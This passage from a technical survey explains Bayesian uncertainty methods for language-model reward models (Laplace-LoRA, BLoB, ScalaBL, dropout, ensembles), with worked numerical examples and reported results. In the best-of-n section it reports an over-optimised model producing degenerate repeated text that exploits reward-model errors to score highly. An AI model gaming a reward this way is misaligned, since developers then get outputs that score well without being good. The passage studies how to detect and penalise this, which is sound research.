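Several of these approximations become exact if the developer freezes the backbone and trains only a linear reward head. The reward is then $w \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is the feature vector of the answer, and the reward difference is $w \cdot d$, where $d$ is the difference between the two feature vectors. The curvature $p(1-p)$ from the one-weight example now multiplies the outer product $dd^\top$, so

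$$H = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top$$

with nothing left out. The weight $p_i(1-p_i)$ is largest where the model is undecided. The loss also has only one minimum. *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* (2020) gives this as the reason why the Gaussian is a faithful approximation for linearised classifiers.

Suppose that there are two features and the prior precision is 1. The dataset has 40 comparisons in which the answers differ by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second, and each has weight 0.25. Then

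$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 + 40 \times 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 11 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{11} = 0.30$ along the first feature and 1 along the second, where it is unchanged from the prior. For a new pair that differs by one unit in both features, the standard deviation of the reward difference is $\sqrt{0.09 + 1} = 1.04$, nearly all of it from the second feature. The mutual information between label and parameters is 0.09 nats for a pair that differs only in the second feature and 0.01 nats for a pair that differs only in the first.

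Weights of 0.25 mean that the labels split evenly. If 33 of the 40 labels had gone to the answer with more of the first feature, the most probable value of $w_1$ would be 1.33, the predicted probability 0.79 and each weight 0.16. The standard deviation along the first feature would then be 0.36.

The formula for $s^2$ already uses the reward difference, so errors shared by the two answers cancel. $H$ is also small enough to use without further approximation. With 4,096 features, it has 16.8 million entries, which take up about 67 megabytes.

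### Laplace-LoRA

With adapters throughout the network, the full Hessian is far too large to store. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* applied the approximation to rank-8 adapters in Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 and named the method Laplace-LoRA. The adapters had about 6 million trainable parameters, so the full Hessian would have had about 36 trillion entries.

The method first treats each layer separately, which sets the correlations between layers to zero. Within a layer it uses Kronecker-factored curvature. If a layer has input $a$, and the log-likelihood has gradient $g$ with respect to the layer's output, one training example contributes

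$$(a a^\top) \otimes (g g^\top)$$

where the Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. Instead of summing these large products over the dataset, the method sums the two small matrices separately and stores only those. The first matrix of a rank-8 adapter has 4,096 inputs and 8 outputs, so its curvature has over a billion entries, but the two factors have only 16.8 million and 64.

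Storing even 16.8 million numbers would cancel the memory savings of LoRA, because the frozen weight matrix holds just as many. Laplace-LoRA therefore approximates the large factor as $UU^\top$, where $U$ has only a few columns. It processes the training examples one at a time, appending each new vector to $U$ as a column, then keeping only the strongest directions, so it never forms the large matrix. Discarding directions can only widen the posterior, because the precision in them falls back to the prior's. The same structure makes determinants faster to compute. With adapters of rank 4 and ten columns in $U$, a determinant of size 16,384 reduces to one of size 40. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses the method with the same Fisher matrix and layer-by-layer factors.

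The determinant matters because it appears in the rule for choosing the prior precision $\lambda$. This rule maximises the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. For $K$ parameters, the Laplace approximation gives

$$\log p(D \mid \lambda) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\lambda^K}{\det H}$$

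where $p_i$ is the probability that the trained model gives to label $i$. A large $\lambda$ does badly in the second term if the trained weights are large, and a small $\lambda$ does badly in the third, because it spreads the prior over many weights that the data rule out. This takes no validation data, which is a real advantage with a few hundred comparisons.

The choice of $\lambda$ can also reduce an overtrained model's overconfidence. The Laplace-LoRA experiments used no weight penalty during fine-tuning, so the trained weights could grow very large. Suppose a model has one weight, is trained on ten comparisons that all went the same way, and stops training at a predicted probability of 0.999, or a reward difference of 6.9. The total curvature from the ten comparisons is only 0.01. The marginal likelihood is highest at a prior precision of about 0.01 too, so the standard deviation of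 the reward difference is 7, and the averaged prediction falls from 0.999 to about 0.83, which is sensible after ten unanimous labels.

However, the same $\lambda$ applies to every weight, so it also gives a standard deviation of about 10 to each weight that no comparison has tested. By contrast, if the 40 labels in the two-feature example split evenly, both trained weights are zero and the marginal likelihood keeps rising as $\lambda$ grows. The uncertainty about the second feature then shrinks toward zero, even though no label bears on that feature.

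The original results, from 2023, were for multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, on six datasets with mostly fewer than 10,000 training examples. The largest improvement in calibration was on the smaller version of Winogrande, a set of two-option questions that test common sense:

| Method | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Test log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.4% | 31.2% | −3.15 |
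| Ensemble of three | 68.0% | 24.7% | −2.46 |
| Laplace, output-layer adapter only | 67.4% | 22.8% | −0.98 |
| Laplace, all adapters | 67.3% | 2.1% | −0.60 |

Assigning a probability of 0.5 to every answer would score −0.69, so the ordinary model's log-likelihood was far worse than a coin flip's, even though the model was right two times in three. On BoolQ, where ordinary fine-tuning was already well calibrated, the log-likelihood improved only from −0.35 to −0.34. Applying Laplace to all adapters worked much better than applying it to the output layer alone, whereas Daxberger and colleagues had found on images that treating only the last layer usually worked better. The two results are not directly comparable, because an adapter on the output layer is much more restricted than a fully trained last layer. In both studies, versions that kept only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, and so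 ignored correlations between weights, did worse.

When validation data were available, temperature scaling, a much simpler method, came close to Laplace. It divides all of a model's scores by one constant, chosen to fit held-out labels. On the same Winogrande set it reached a log-likelihood of −0.68, against −0.66 for Laplace, and on the harder of two sets of science questions its calibration error was lower, 4.6% against 7.5%. So most of the improvement in the table is a correction for general overconfidence, which doesn't require a posterior. However, because temperature scaling applies the same constant to every pair, it can't identify the pairs with high epistemic uncertainty, which is necessary for choosing queries.

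When tested on unfamiliar subjects, a model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, had a calibration error of 34.2% on health questions and 35.2% on law questions. The Laplace approximation reduced these errors to 17.9% and 24.7%, but the model was still far too confident on law, where it answered only 37% of the questions correctly.

### Reward models and best-of-n selection

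Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied Laplace-LoRA to a reward model. They tested it on best-of-n selection, which generates $n$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. As $n$ grows, the selected answer is more likely to owe its score to an error in the reward model. In one of their examples, an over-optimised language model wrote an answer that degenerated into repetitions of "ensure integrity and quality". The reward model scored it 7.1, while a larger model used as the judge scored it −0.9.

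That judge, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on the AlpacaFarm dataset of human preferences, stood in for people throughout the experiment. A Pythia language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two answers to each of a set of instructions, and the judge's scores determined which one was preferred. Yang and colleagues used these preferences to train a reward model with only 70 million parameters and rank-8 adapters. They then generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 further prompts, and compared selection by the plain score $\hat r$ with selection by two penalised scores:

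$$\tilde r = \hat r - k\sqrt{\Lambda} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde r = \hat r - k\Lambda$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the Laplace variance of the answer's score, and $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one answer scores 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and another scores 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With $k = 1$, the first penalty reduces the scores to 1 and 1.5, and the second reduces them to −1 and 1.75, so both reverse the ranking.

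Without a penalty, the judge's score for the selected answers rose with $n$ at first, then fell when $n$ was very large. Both penalties gave better results at very large $n$. Yang and colleagues call the benefits considerable, but they show them only as curves and don't state the size of the gain. The two penalties performed similarly for $k$ between 1 and 10, with perhaps a slight advantage for the variance. With stronger penalties, selection by the standard deviation deteriorated more than selection by the variance.

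One possible reason is that $\Lambda$ measures uncertainty about a single answer's score, and all the answers to a prompt share part of that uncertainty. If the shared part is independent of the rest, it adds the same amount to every answer's variance, so it doesn't affect the ranking under the variance penalty. It can change the ranking under the standard deviation penalty, because it brings the standard deviations closer together. Two answers with variances of 1 and 4 have standard deviations of 1 and 2, but if both also share a variance of 21, the standard deviations become 4.7 and 5.0, and the two penalties are nearly equal.

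The penalty also grew with $n$, so the answers with the most extreme scores tended to have the largest estimated uncertainty. This is encouraging for inputs far from the training data, and the linear head shows how it can happen. In the version of the two-feature example with 33 labels out of 40, suppose a new pair differs by 100 units in both features. The trained weights give a reward difference of 133 and a probability of almost 1. Under the Laplace posterior, the standard deviation of the reward difference grows in proportion to the distance, as the difference itself does, so the probability is about 0.9 however far out the pair lies.

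Distance here means distance in the features, or in the gradients if there are adapters. A bizarre answer will therefore have a small variance if the backbone gives it the same features as an ordinary one. The experiment also doesn't show why the penalty worked. A variance that is higher for unfamiliar answers would help, but so might any quantity that rises with extreme scores, and Yang and colleagues don't separate the two explanations. Their labels also came from a single model, so the reward model wasn't exposed to disagreement between people.

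### Where the approximation breaks

A Gaussian around one set of weights leaves out very different settings that fit the comparisons equally well. This doesn't affect a linear head, whose loss has a single minimum, but a head with hidden layers or a set of adapters can have many minima. Daxberger and colleagues accept that the method is local but argue that this may limit it less than one would think. Their own results are mixed. On photographs unlike those in the training set, Laplace lowered a network's average confidence from 76% to 69%, and an ensemble lowered it to 65%. But Laplace barely improved how well confidence separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones. On a standard measure of this, where chance is 50%, the plain network scored 92.1%, Laplace 92.2% and the ensemble 94.0%. Fitting a Gaussian around each member of an ensemble can cover several minima, and Yang and colleagues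 report further gains from that combination.

A Gaussian can't represent the lopsided posterior that a very small dataset can produce. After ten unanimous labels, for example, the data count strongly against negative weights, but only the prior limits large positive ones. The curvature is also unreliable, because each example's contribution is scaled by a factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is a prediction the model has made from almost no data. If the right probability is 0.8 and the model predicts 0.999, the factor is 0.001 instead of 0.16. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) suspect that a poor Hessian caused Laplace-LoRA's weak results in active learning, where their training sets started at ten examples.

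Memory is also a limit, mainly at prediction time. Fitting Laplace-LoRA added only about 1–5% to the memory needed for fine-tuning, but Samplawski and colleagues found that its memory use during prediction grew much faster with model size than that of any other method they tried. A likely reason is that linearised prediction needs a gradient with respect to every adapter weight for each new input, while other methods only run the network forwards.

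Leaving the weights $p_i(1-p_i)$ out of the linear head's Hessian and summing the plain outer products simplifies the calculation but understates the uncertainty. The precision then depends only on which pairs people compared, so it doesn't need updating as the predictions change. But no weight exceeds 0.25, so each comparison counts at least four times as much as it should. In the two-feature example, the standard deviation along the first feature comes out as 0.16 instead of 0.30.

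If every prediction were 0.5, also multiplying the prior precision by 4 would restore the correct ranking of pairs by uncertainty. No such correction exists when the predictions differ. Suppose the dataset also had 100 comparisons that differ only by one unit in the second feature, each with a predicted probability of 0.99. When each comparison is weighted by p(1 − p), where p is its predicted probability, the standard deviations are 0.30 for the first feature's coefficient and 0.71 for the second's. Without this weighting they are 0.16 and 0.10, which reverses their order. A penalty on uncertain scores would then be larger for answers that rely on the first feature, even though the comparisons determine its coefficient more precisely.

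## Variational inference and dropout: learning how much noise the weights can bear

The Laplace approximation sets the width of its Gaussian after training, from the curvature at a single point, whereas variational inference learns the width during training. Each weight has a mean and a standard deviation. Training adds random noise with that standard deviation to the mean, and the optimiser adjusts both numbers. It reduces the noise on weights that the data determine precisely, because noise there makes the predictions worse, and can leave it large on the others.

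### The variational objective

The method starts with a family of simple distributions $q(\theta)$, usually independent Gaussians, and looks for the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\ln q - \ln p]$, which is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Nobody can compute the divergence from the posterior directly, because that requires the exact marginal likelihood, $p(D)$. But Bayes' rule gives

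$$\ln p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(D\mid\theta)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)}_{\text{objective}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta\mid D)\big)$$

The left side doesn't depend on $q$, so raising the objective by any amount lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The objective contains only the likelihood and the prior, which are both available. Its first term is the expected log-likelihood of the labels under noisy weights, and its second is a penalty for moving away from the prior.

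In the one-weight example, let $q$ have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and let the prior have mean 0 and variance 1. The penalty is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}(m^2 + s^2 - 1) - \ln s$$

If the predictions are near 0.5, noise raises the expected loss on $n$ comparisons by about $ns^2/8$. Minimising $ns^2/8 + s^2/2 - \ln s$ gives $s = 1/\sqrt{1+n/4}$, the same width as the Laplace approximation. The two methods differ when the loss is not quadratic, because variational inference averages the loss over the whole width of $q$. Variational inference is therefore less affected when an overtrained model lies on a flat part of the loss.

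Each training step draws a random number $\epsilon$ from a standard Gaussian and sets $w = m + s\epsilon$. This reparameterisation trick makes $w$ a differentiable function of $m$ and $s$, so the usual gradient calculation works for both.

### What happens when the divergence counts for less

The expected log-likelihood is a sum over comparisons, so it grows with the dataset, while the divergence of a given $q$ from the prior stays the same. The prior supplies half of the posterior precision with 4 comparisons at $p = 0.5$, but only about 1/2,500 of it with 10,000.

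Practitioners often multiply the divergence by a weight $\beta$ below 1. This is equivalent to counting every comparison $1/\beta$ times, since dividing the whole objective by $\beta$ doesn't change its optimum. At $\beta = 0.1$, the standard deviation after 4 comparisons is 0.30 instead of 0.71, as if there had been 40. With little data, the prediction also gets worse. After ten unanimous labels, the predicted probability at the peak of the posterior is 0.84 with the full divergence and 0.97 with a tenth of it. After a thousand labels that split 80 to 20, it is 0.80 in both cases, although the standard deviation still falls from 0.08 to 0.025. At $\beta = 0$, no term in the objective rewards noise, so the best $q$ is a point estimate.

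The reason to do this anyway is that the full objective may favour a model that hardly learns anything. The divergence adds up over every random weight, and an adapted language model can have millions of them, while 500 comparisons can improve the log-likelihood over coin-flipping by at most 347 nats.

### BLoB: a mean and a variance for each entry of one matrix

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, applied variational inference to LoRA adapters. The name stands for Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation. The weights of an adapted layer are

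$$W = W_0 + B(M + \Omega \circ E)$$

where $M$ holds the means of the entries of $A$, $\Omega$ holds their standard deviations, $E$ is fresh Gaussian noise, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. For a layer of width 4,096 and rank 8, $\Omega$ has 32,768 entries, half as many as the whole adapter pair.

$B$ starts at zero and has no noise, because noise in both matrices would make the product $BA$ fluctuate wildly from the first step. When Wang and colleagues gave both matrices the same noise, training failed on all six datasets. Training succeeded with much smaller noise on $B$, but the log-likelihood on the small Winogrande set was −0.80, worse than the −0.63 with noise on $A$ alone.

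They double the weight on the divergence from one mini-batch to the next within each training cycle, so the model fits the data first and the penalty comes almost entirely at the end. They also set the length of the cycle as though a dataset of $L_0$ examples had $100 \cdot L_0^{\pi/8}$. This keeps the penalty's progress similar across datasets when each gets 5,000 training steps, but it treats 640 examples as about 1,265, and 9,430 as about 3,640. Compared with the same schedule without the adjustment, the divergence counts for about half as much on the smaller dataset and 2.6 times as much on the larger one, which is the opposite of what a method meant to handle scarce data should do.

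The standard deviations also need time to grow. If the comparisons don't constrain a weight, its noise should end up as wide as the prior, but training starts with small noise because large noise would ruin the predictions. In a simulation that minimised only the divergence, a common parameterisation (the softplus function) took nearly 100,000 steps to get from 0.01 to a prior width of 1. Wang and colleagues write each standard deviation as a square instead, which took about 5,000 steps. If training stops too early, the unconstrained weights look well determined only because their noise started small.

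On the small Winogrande set, which has 640 training examples, BLoB had these results with LLaMA 2:

| Method | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Test log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.0% | 29.8% | −3.17 |
| BLoB, mean weights only | 70.9% | 20.6% | −0.91 |
| BLoB, average of 10 samples | 69.1% | 9.4% | −0.63 |

Most of the gain in log-likelihood already appears in the second row, which doesn't use the distribution for prediction. Training with noise evidently produced a less overconfident point estimate. Averaging over samples reduced the calibration error further but required ten runs of the network per prediction. On BoolQ, with 9,430 examples, the log-likelihood barely improved, from −0.32 to −0.31.

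### What independent noise leaves out

BLoB draws the noise for each entry of $A$ independently, so it can't represent correlations between entries. In the toy model of length and accuracy, the training pairs determine $w_L + w_A$ but not $w_L - w_A$. The two weights are therefore strongly correlated in the true posterior, where a higher value of one requires a lower value of the other. If a distribution with independent noise gave each weight a wide spread, their sum would also vary widely and the fit to the training labels would suffer, so the optimiser narrows both spreads.

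After 100 comparisons at $p = 0.5$, the best approximation by independent Gaussians has a standard deviation of 0.20 for each weight and 0.28 for their difference, whose true standard deviation is 1.41. For the long wrong answer against the short right one, the approximation gives a mutual information of about 0.01 nats instead of 0.15, so using it to choose which comparisons to label would miss the one that most needs a label.

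How much this affects BLoB depends on how the backbone encodes such features. Every entry of $A$ passes through $B$, so the weights of the full matrix $W$ are not independent. But $B$ combines the rows of $A$ and introduces no correlations between columns, which correspond to input features. If length and accuracy were two separate input features of a layer, that layer would have the same problem as the toy model.

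### ScalaBL: noise on a vector as long as the rank

Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, use far fewer random quantities. Their method, ScalaBL, inserts a vector between the two adapter matrices and adds noise only to that:

$$W = W_0 + B\,\mathrm{diag}(s_\mu + s_\sigma \circ \epsilon)\,A$$

At rank 8, the vector has 8 entries, so the example layer needs 8 standard deviations instead of BLoB's 32,768. It also needs 8 means, which LoRA doesn't have. These counts don't depend on the layer's width. For a model with 7 billion parameters, ScalaBL adds 912 numbers and BLoB adds about 1.6 million.

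This saving limits the uncertainty that the noise can represent. An adapter of rank 8 is a sum of eight learned changes to the layer, and each entry of the vector scales one of them. The noise represents uncertainty about how strongly to apply each change, but not about whether the change should respond to different features. If an input has no component along any of the eight rows of $A$, ScalaBL adds no noise to the layer's output, even if the input is very unfamiliar, while BLoB would still add some.

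With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this method was almost as well calibrated as BLoB on the small Winogrande set. It reduced the calibration error from 20.1% to 8.9%, compared with 7.9% for BLoB. With the 32-billion-parameter version, it reduced the error only from 12.9% to 10.9%, while BLoB reached 7.5%. As in the BLoB experiments, these are multiple-choice questions, so the results don't show how well either method works on human preferences.

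A published value of $\beta$, the weight on the divergence, is hard to interpret without knowing whether the loss sums or averages the log-likelihood. ScalaBL follows BLoB's schedule for this weight but caps it at 0.1. Its training algorithm averages the log-likelihood over each mini-batch, so the weight that matches the full objective is $1/n$, or 0.0016 for 640 examples. Although 0.1 looks small, it is well above this value. The schedule keeps the weight far below the cap for most mini-batches.

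### Training-Free Bayesianization

In *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) add noise to the weights of a finished adapter without training it further. They keep the existing weights as the mean and look for the largest noise that does little harm to the adapter's performance. One number, $\sigma_q$, sets the noise for the entire network.

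To apply it evenly, they first rewrite $B$ by a singular value decomposition, $B = U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)\,V^\top$, and move $V^\top$ over to the other matrix:

$$B' = U\,\mathrm{diag}(d), \qquad A' = V^\top A$$

The product $B'A'$ is unchanged. Row $i$ of $A'$ gets noise with standard deviation $\sigma_q/d_i$. Multiplying by $B'$ cancels the $d_i$, so the full weight matrix has the same amount of noise in every direction the adapter can reach. A binary search finds the largest $\sigma_q$ for which the loss on a reference dataset changes by no more than a tolerance, typically 0.3%. The reference dataset can be the training set, and it doesn't need labels, since the adapter's own predictions can replace them.

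Shi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their search is equivalent to maximising the variational objective with some weight on the divergence. But the tolerance determines that weight, so the result need not match the posterior. In the one-weight example, noise raises the average loss by $s^2/8$, so a tolerance of 0.3% of 0.69 allows $s = 0.13$ regardless of the number of comparisons. The posterior standard deviation is 0.71 for 4 comparisons and 0.02 for 10,000, and is close to 0.13 only for about 240.

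A single noise scale also can't distinguish directions the data has tested from those it hasn't. In the two-feature example from the Laplace section, 40 comparisons differ only in the first feature. The search would stop when noise in the first weight became harmful, and the second weight would get the same noise scale of 0.13, although no label gives information about it and its posterior standard deviation is 1. Shi and colleagues advise choosing the tolerance to suit the adapter, with a higher tolerance for an overfitted one. That may well improve calibration, but the width then reflects a judgement about the adapter and is more accurately called a measured tolerance to noise than a posterior.

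### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is older than any of these methods and needs no new parameters. It randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero at each training step, which discourages overfitting. Developers ordinarily switch it off for prediction. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the network several times with different values zeroed at random, and treats the runs as posterior samples.

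*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) justified this. Zeroing an input to a layer has the same effect as zeroing the weights attached to it, so dropout defines a distribution $q$ in which each such group of weights is either at its trained value or at zero. Training with dropout estimates the expected log-likelihood under $q$, and an ordinary penalty on large weights approximates the divergence from a Gaussian prior. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski et al.) includes the method as a standard baseline, but it has helped little with adapters. In the BLoB experiments, ten runs at a dropout rate of 0.1 improved the log-likelihood on the small Winogrande set only from −3.17 to −2.79.

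Ian Osband objected in *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016) that at a fixed dropout rate the spread of predictions across runs need not shrink as data accumulate. Suppose that 80% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B, and the model has a single weight on one feature, which dropout removes in 10% of runs. With plenty of labels, training settles on a reward difference of 1.39 when the feature is present, and the difference is 0 when it isn't. The standard deviation across runs is then 0.42, and it stays there however many more labels are added. The posterior standard deviation falls from 0.08 after a thousand labels to 0.025 after ten thousand.

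Lowering the dropout rate as the dataset grows would answer part of the objection, and since the rate is a parameter of $q$, the variational objective could in principle set it. But each weight's spread under $q$ would still be proportional to the weight's size. Suppose no comparison tests a feature and the weight penalty has shrunk its weight to zero. Removing the feature then changes nothing, so dropout gives no uncertainty about its weight, even though the true posterior for that weight is as wide as the prior.

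In *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Active Exploration*, Mehta and colleagues (2023) nevertheless used dropout with direct preference optimisation (DPO), because it estimates a full language model's uncertainty with little computation. They used the estimate to choose which prompts to collect comparisons for. DPO's implicit reward varies between runs. The reference model is fixed, so all the spread comes from the trained model's log-probabilities, multiplied by $\beta$ (here DPO's constant, not the weight on the divergence). If the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities has a standard deviation of 5 across runs and $\beta$ is 0.1, the reward difference has a standard deviation of 0.5. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so longer answers will tend to have a larger spread simply because they have more tokens.

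Shared errors cancel only if the same posterior sample scores both answers, but standard dropout code draws a new random selection for every answer, or even every token. In the earlier example of two scores with strongly correlated errors, separate selections would raise the standard deviation of the reward difference from 0.45 to 1.41. BLoB carries the same risk because it varies the noise between the examples in a mini-batch to speed up training.

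### A posterior inferred from demonstrations

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) uses the variational objective without putting a distribution on the weights. The model takes a few labelled comparisons as part of its input and predicts how the same judge would decide a new pair. The posterior is over the probability $z$ that the judge prefers the first answer of that pair.

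The reward head gives each answer two numbers, a utility $u$ and a confidence score $c$. From these the model forms a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with mean $\mu$ and concentration $\tau$:

$$\mu = \sigma(u_1 - u_2), \qquad \tau = \ln(1+e^{c_1}) + \ln(1+e^{c_2}) + 1$$

The mean is the Bradley-Terry probability, and a larger $\tau$ makes the distribution narrower. Training minimises

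$$-\mathbb{E}_q[\ln z] + \frac{\lambda}{N}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\text{uniform}\big)$$

where $z$ is the probability of the answer people chose and $N$ is the number of demonstrations. Hong and colleagues trained it on a general preference dataset, starting from language models with 3 and 4 billion parameters.

Accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, rose from 60.5% with one demonstration to 70.8% with 64, though a fixed Bradley-Terry model reached 70.2% without any. Demonstrations also let the model follow a different standard without retraining, which is more distinctive. When the demonstrations had reversed labels, the model chose the reversed preference in up to 89% of new pairs.

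An ablation on safety preferences isolates the effect of the divergence term. Hong and colleagues reversed a varying fraction of the demonstrations and measured the gap between that fraction and the fraction of the model's decisions on new pairs that were reversed. With 32 demonstrations, the average gap was 0.26 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, 0.25 for the Beta model without the divergence, 0.14 with a constant weight on the divergence, and 0.10 with the weight $\lambda/N$. So the Beta distribution contributed almost nothing without the divergence. They call this gap a calibration error, but it differs from the calibration error defined earlier. If 70% of the demonstrations point one way, a model could correctly give a probability of 0.7 to every new pair and side with the majority every time, and its gap would be 0.3.

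$\tau$ probably does not measure epistemic uncertainty. Hong and colleagues prove that the loss on a single pair has a unique minimum at $\tau = 2 + N/\lambda$. The same calculation gives the same $\tau$ for pairs whose labels split in any proportion; only the mean changes. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and 8 demonstrations, the optimal concentration is 82 for every pair, no matter how unfamiliar the pair is or how much its labels disagree. A trained network won't reach this optimum exactly, so $\tau$ may vary in useful ways, but the loss does not encourage this variation. The weights are also a point estimate, so the model does not represent the uncertainty about them that remains after training.

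In a final experiment, Hong and colleagues used the model as the reward for training a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on mathematics. With $\lambda = 0.1$, accuracy on the MATH500 test was 53.8%, against 51.4% with a Bradley-Terry reward and 50.4% with a program that checks the final answer. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it was 50.2%, so the advantage depends on $\lambda$. The reward was the utility multiplied by a positive function of the confidence score, which they describe as a heuristic. Adding the same constant to every utility changes no predicted preference, but it can change which answer gets the higher reward. For example, two answers with utilities 1 and 0.9 and confidence factors 1 and 2 get rewards of 1 and 1.8. Subtracting 2 from both utilities changes the rewards to −1 and −2.2, which reverses their order.

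## Ensembles and epistemic neural networks: disagreement between trained models

The Laplace approximation, variational inference and dropout all work around one trained model. An ensemble consists of several models trained separately, and their disagreement is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave a recipe for neural networks. They train $M$ networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights and with the data in a different order, and average the predicted probabilities. For a reward model this gives

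$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r_{\theta_m}(x,y_1) - r_{\theta_m}(x,y_2)\big)$$

They recommend $M = 5$ by default. The formula replaces the integral in the posterior average with $M$ equally weighted samples, so the entropy decomposition still applies.

An ensemble's averaged prediction never has a higher log loss than its members' average log loss. If two members predict 0.1 and 0.9, their average loss is 1.20 and the ensemble's is 0.69, whichever answer people choose. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still describes deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard, although their lead over approximate Bayesian methods narrows once each member is well calibrated.

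### Where the disagreement comes from

Random initialization makes ensemble members disagree only if the loss has several minima, as it can for LoRA adapters and heads with hidden layers. With a penalty on large weights, the loss for a linear head has one minimum, so ten linear heads that differ only in initialization converge to the same model, whether they are trained on 4 comparisons or 10,000.

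Bootstrapping gives each member its own dataset by drawing $n$ comparisons at random, with replacement, from the original $n$. A resample of 500 comparisons contains about 316 different ones. When data is plentiful, bootstrapping gives even a linear head a sensible spread. In the one-weight model with a thousand labels split 80 to 20, the standard deviation across members is about 0.08, the same as the posterior's. But with ten unanimous labels, every resample is unanimous too, so the members all agree. Resampling also can't produce disagreement about a feature that no comparison tests.

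Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their ensembles worse, and *Deeply Uncertain* (2020) found no improvement from it. Bootstrapping deprives each member of over a third of the distinct examples, a large loss if random initialization already makes the members varied enough. Preference data may be an exception, since Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, cite evidence that bootstrapping can help when label noise is substantial and varies between inputs.

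Penalties on large weights can also reduce an ensemble's diversity. In the earlier two-feature example, 40 comparisons test the first feature and none tests the second. An ordinary penalty shrinks the second weight to zero in every member, so the members agree about a feature on which they have no data. *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2018) notes that members overfit without a penalty but become too similar with one. It proposes anchoring, which penalises each member's distance from its own random start instead of from zero. The second weight then stays at a different random value in each member.

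*RewardUQ* uses such a penalty, but its strength doesn't match the spread of the starting values. For a head trained on 62,000 comparisons, on a backbone of width 4,096, the strongest setting tested is equivalent to a prior precision of about 0.2 per weight, while the starting values in the first layer have a precision of about 2,100. The random starts therefore add variety, but they are not draws from the prior that the penalty implies.

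### When an ensemble gives exact posterior samples

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed what an ensemble needs to match the posterior exactly in a simple case. The model is linear, the prior is Gaussian with variance $v$, and the labels are numbers with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Each member draws an anchor $\tilde\theta$ from the prior and adds fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every label, giving $\tilde y_i$. It then minimises

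$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\tilde y_i - \theta \cdot x_i)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{v}\lVert \theta - \tilde\theta \rVert^2$$

The solution is an exact sample from the posterior. With one weight, three labels, every $x_i = 1$ and both variances equal to 1, it is

$$\theta = \frac{\tilde y_1 + \tilde y_2 + \tilde y_3 + \tilde\theta}{4}$$

The four terms in the numerator are independent, each with variance 1, so $\theta$ has variance $4/16 = 1/4$. The posterior precision is $1 + 3 = 4$, with 1 from the prior and 3 from the labels, so the posterior variance is also $1/4$.

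Without the noise on the labels, only the anchor varies, and the standard deviation is 0.25 instead of 0.5. With 99 labels, it is 0.01 instead of 0.1. Anchoring alone therefore understates the uncertainty about weights that the data constrains. It is exact for weights that the data does not constrain at all, as *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2018) also found.

### Randomised prior functions

There is another way to get the same sample. Instead of pulling the weights towards an anchor, one draws a random function from the prior, keeps it fixed, and trains a second function so that their sum fits the noisy labels. For a linear model this only relabels the weights. For a deep network it is a different method, in which member $k$ predicts

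$$f_k(x) + p_k(x)$$

where $p_k$ is a random network that never changes and $f_k$ is trained. On the training data, $f_k$ learns to compensate for $p_k$, so the members agree. Far from the data, nothing in the loss makes it compensate, and the members can differ.

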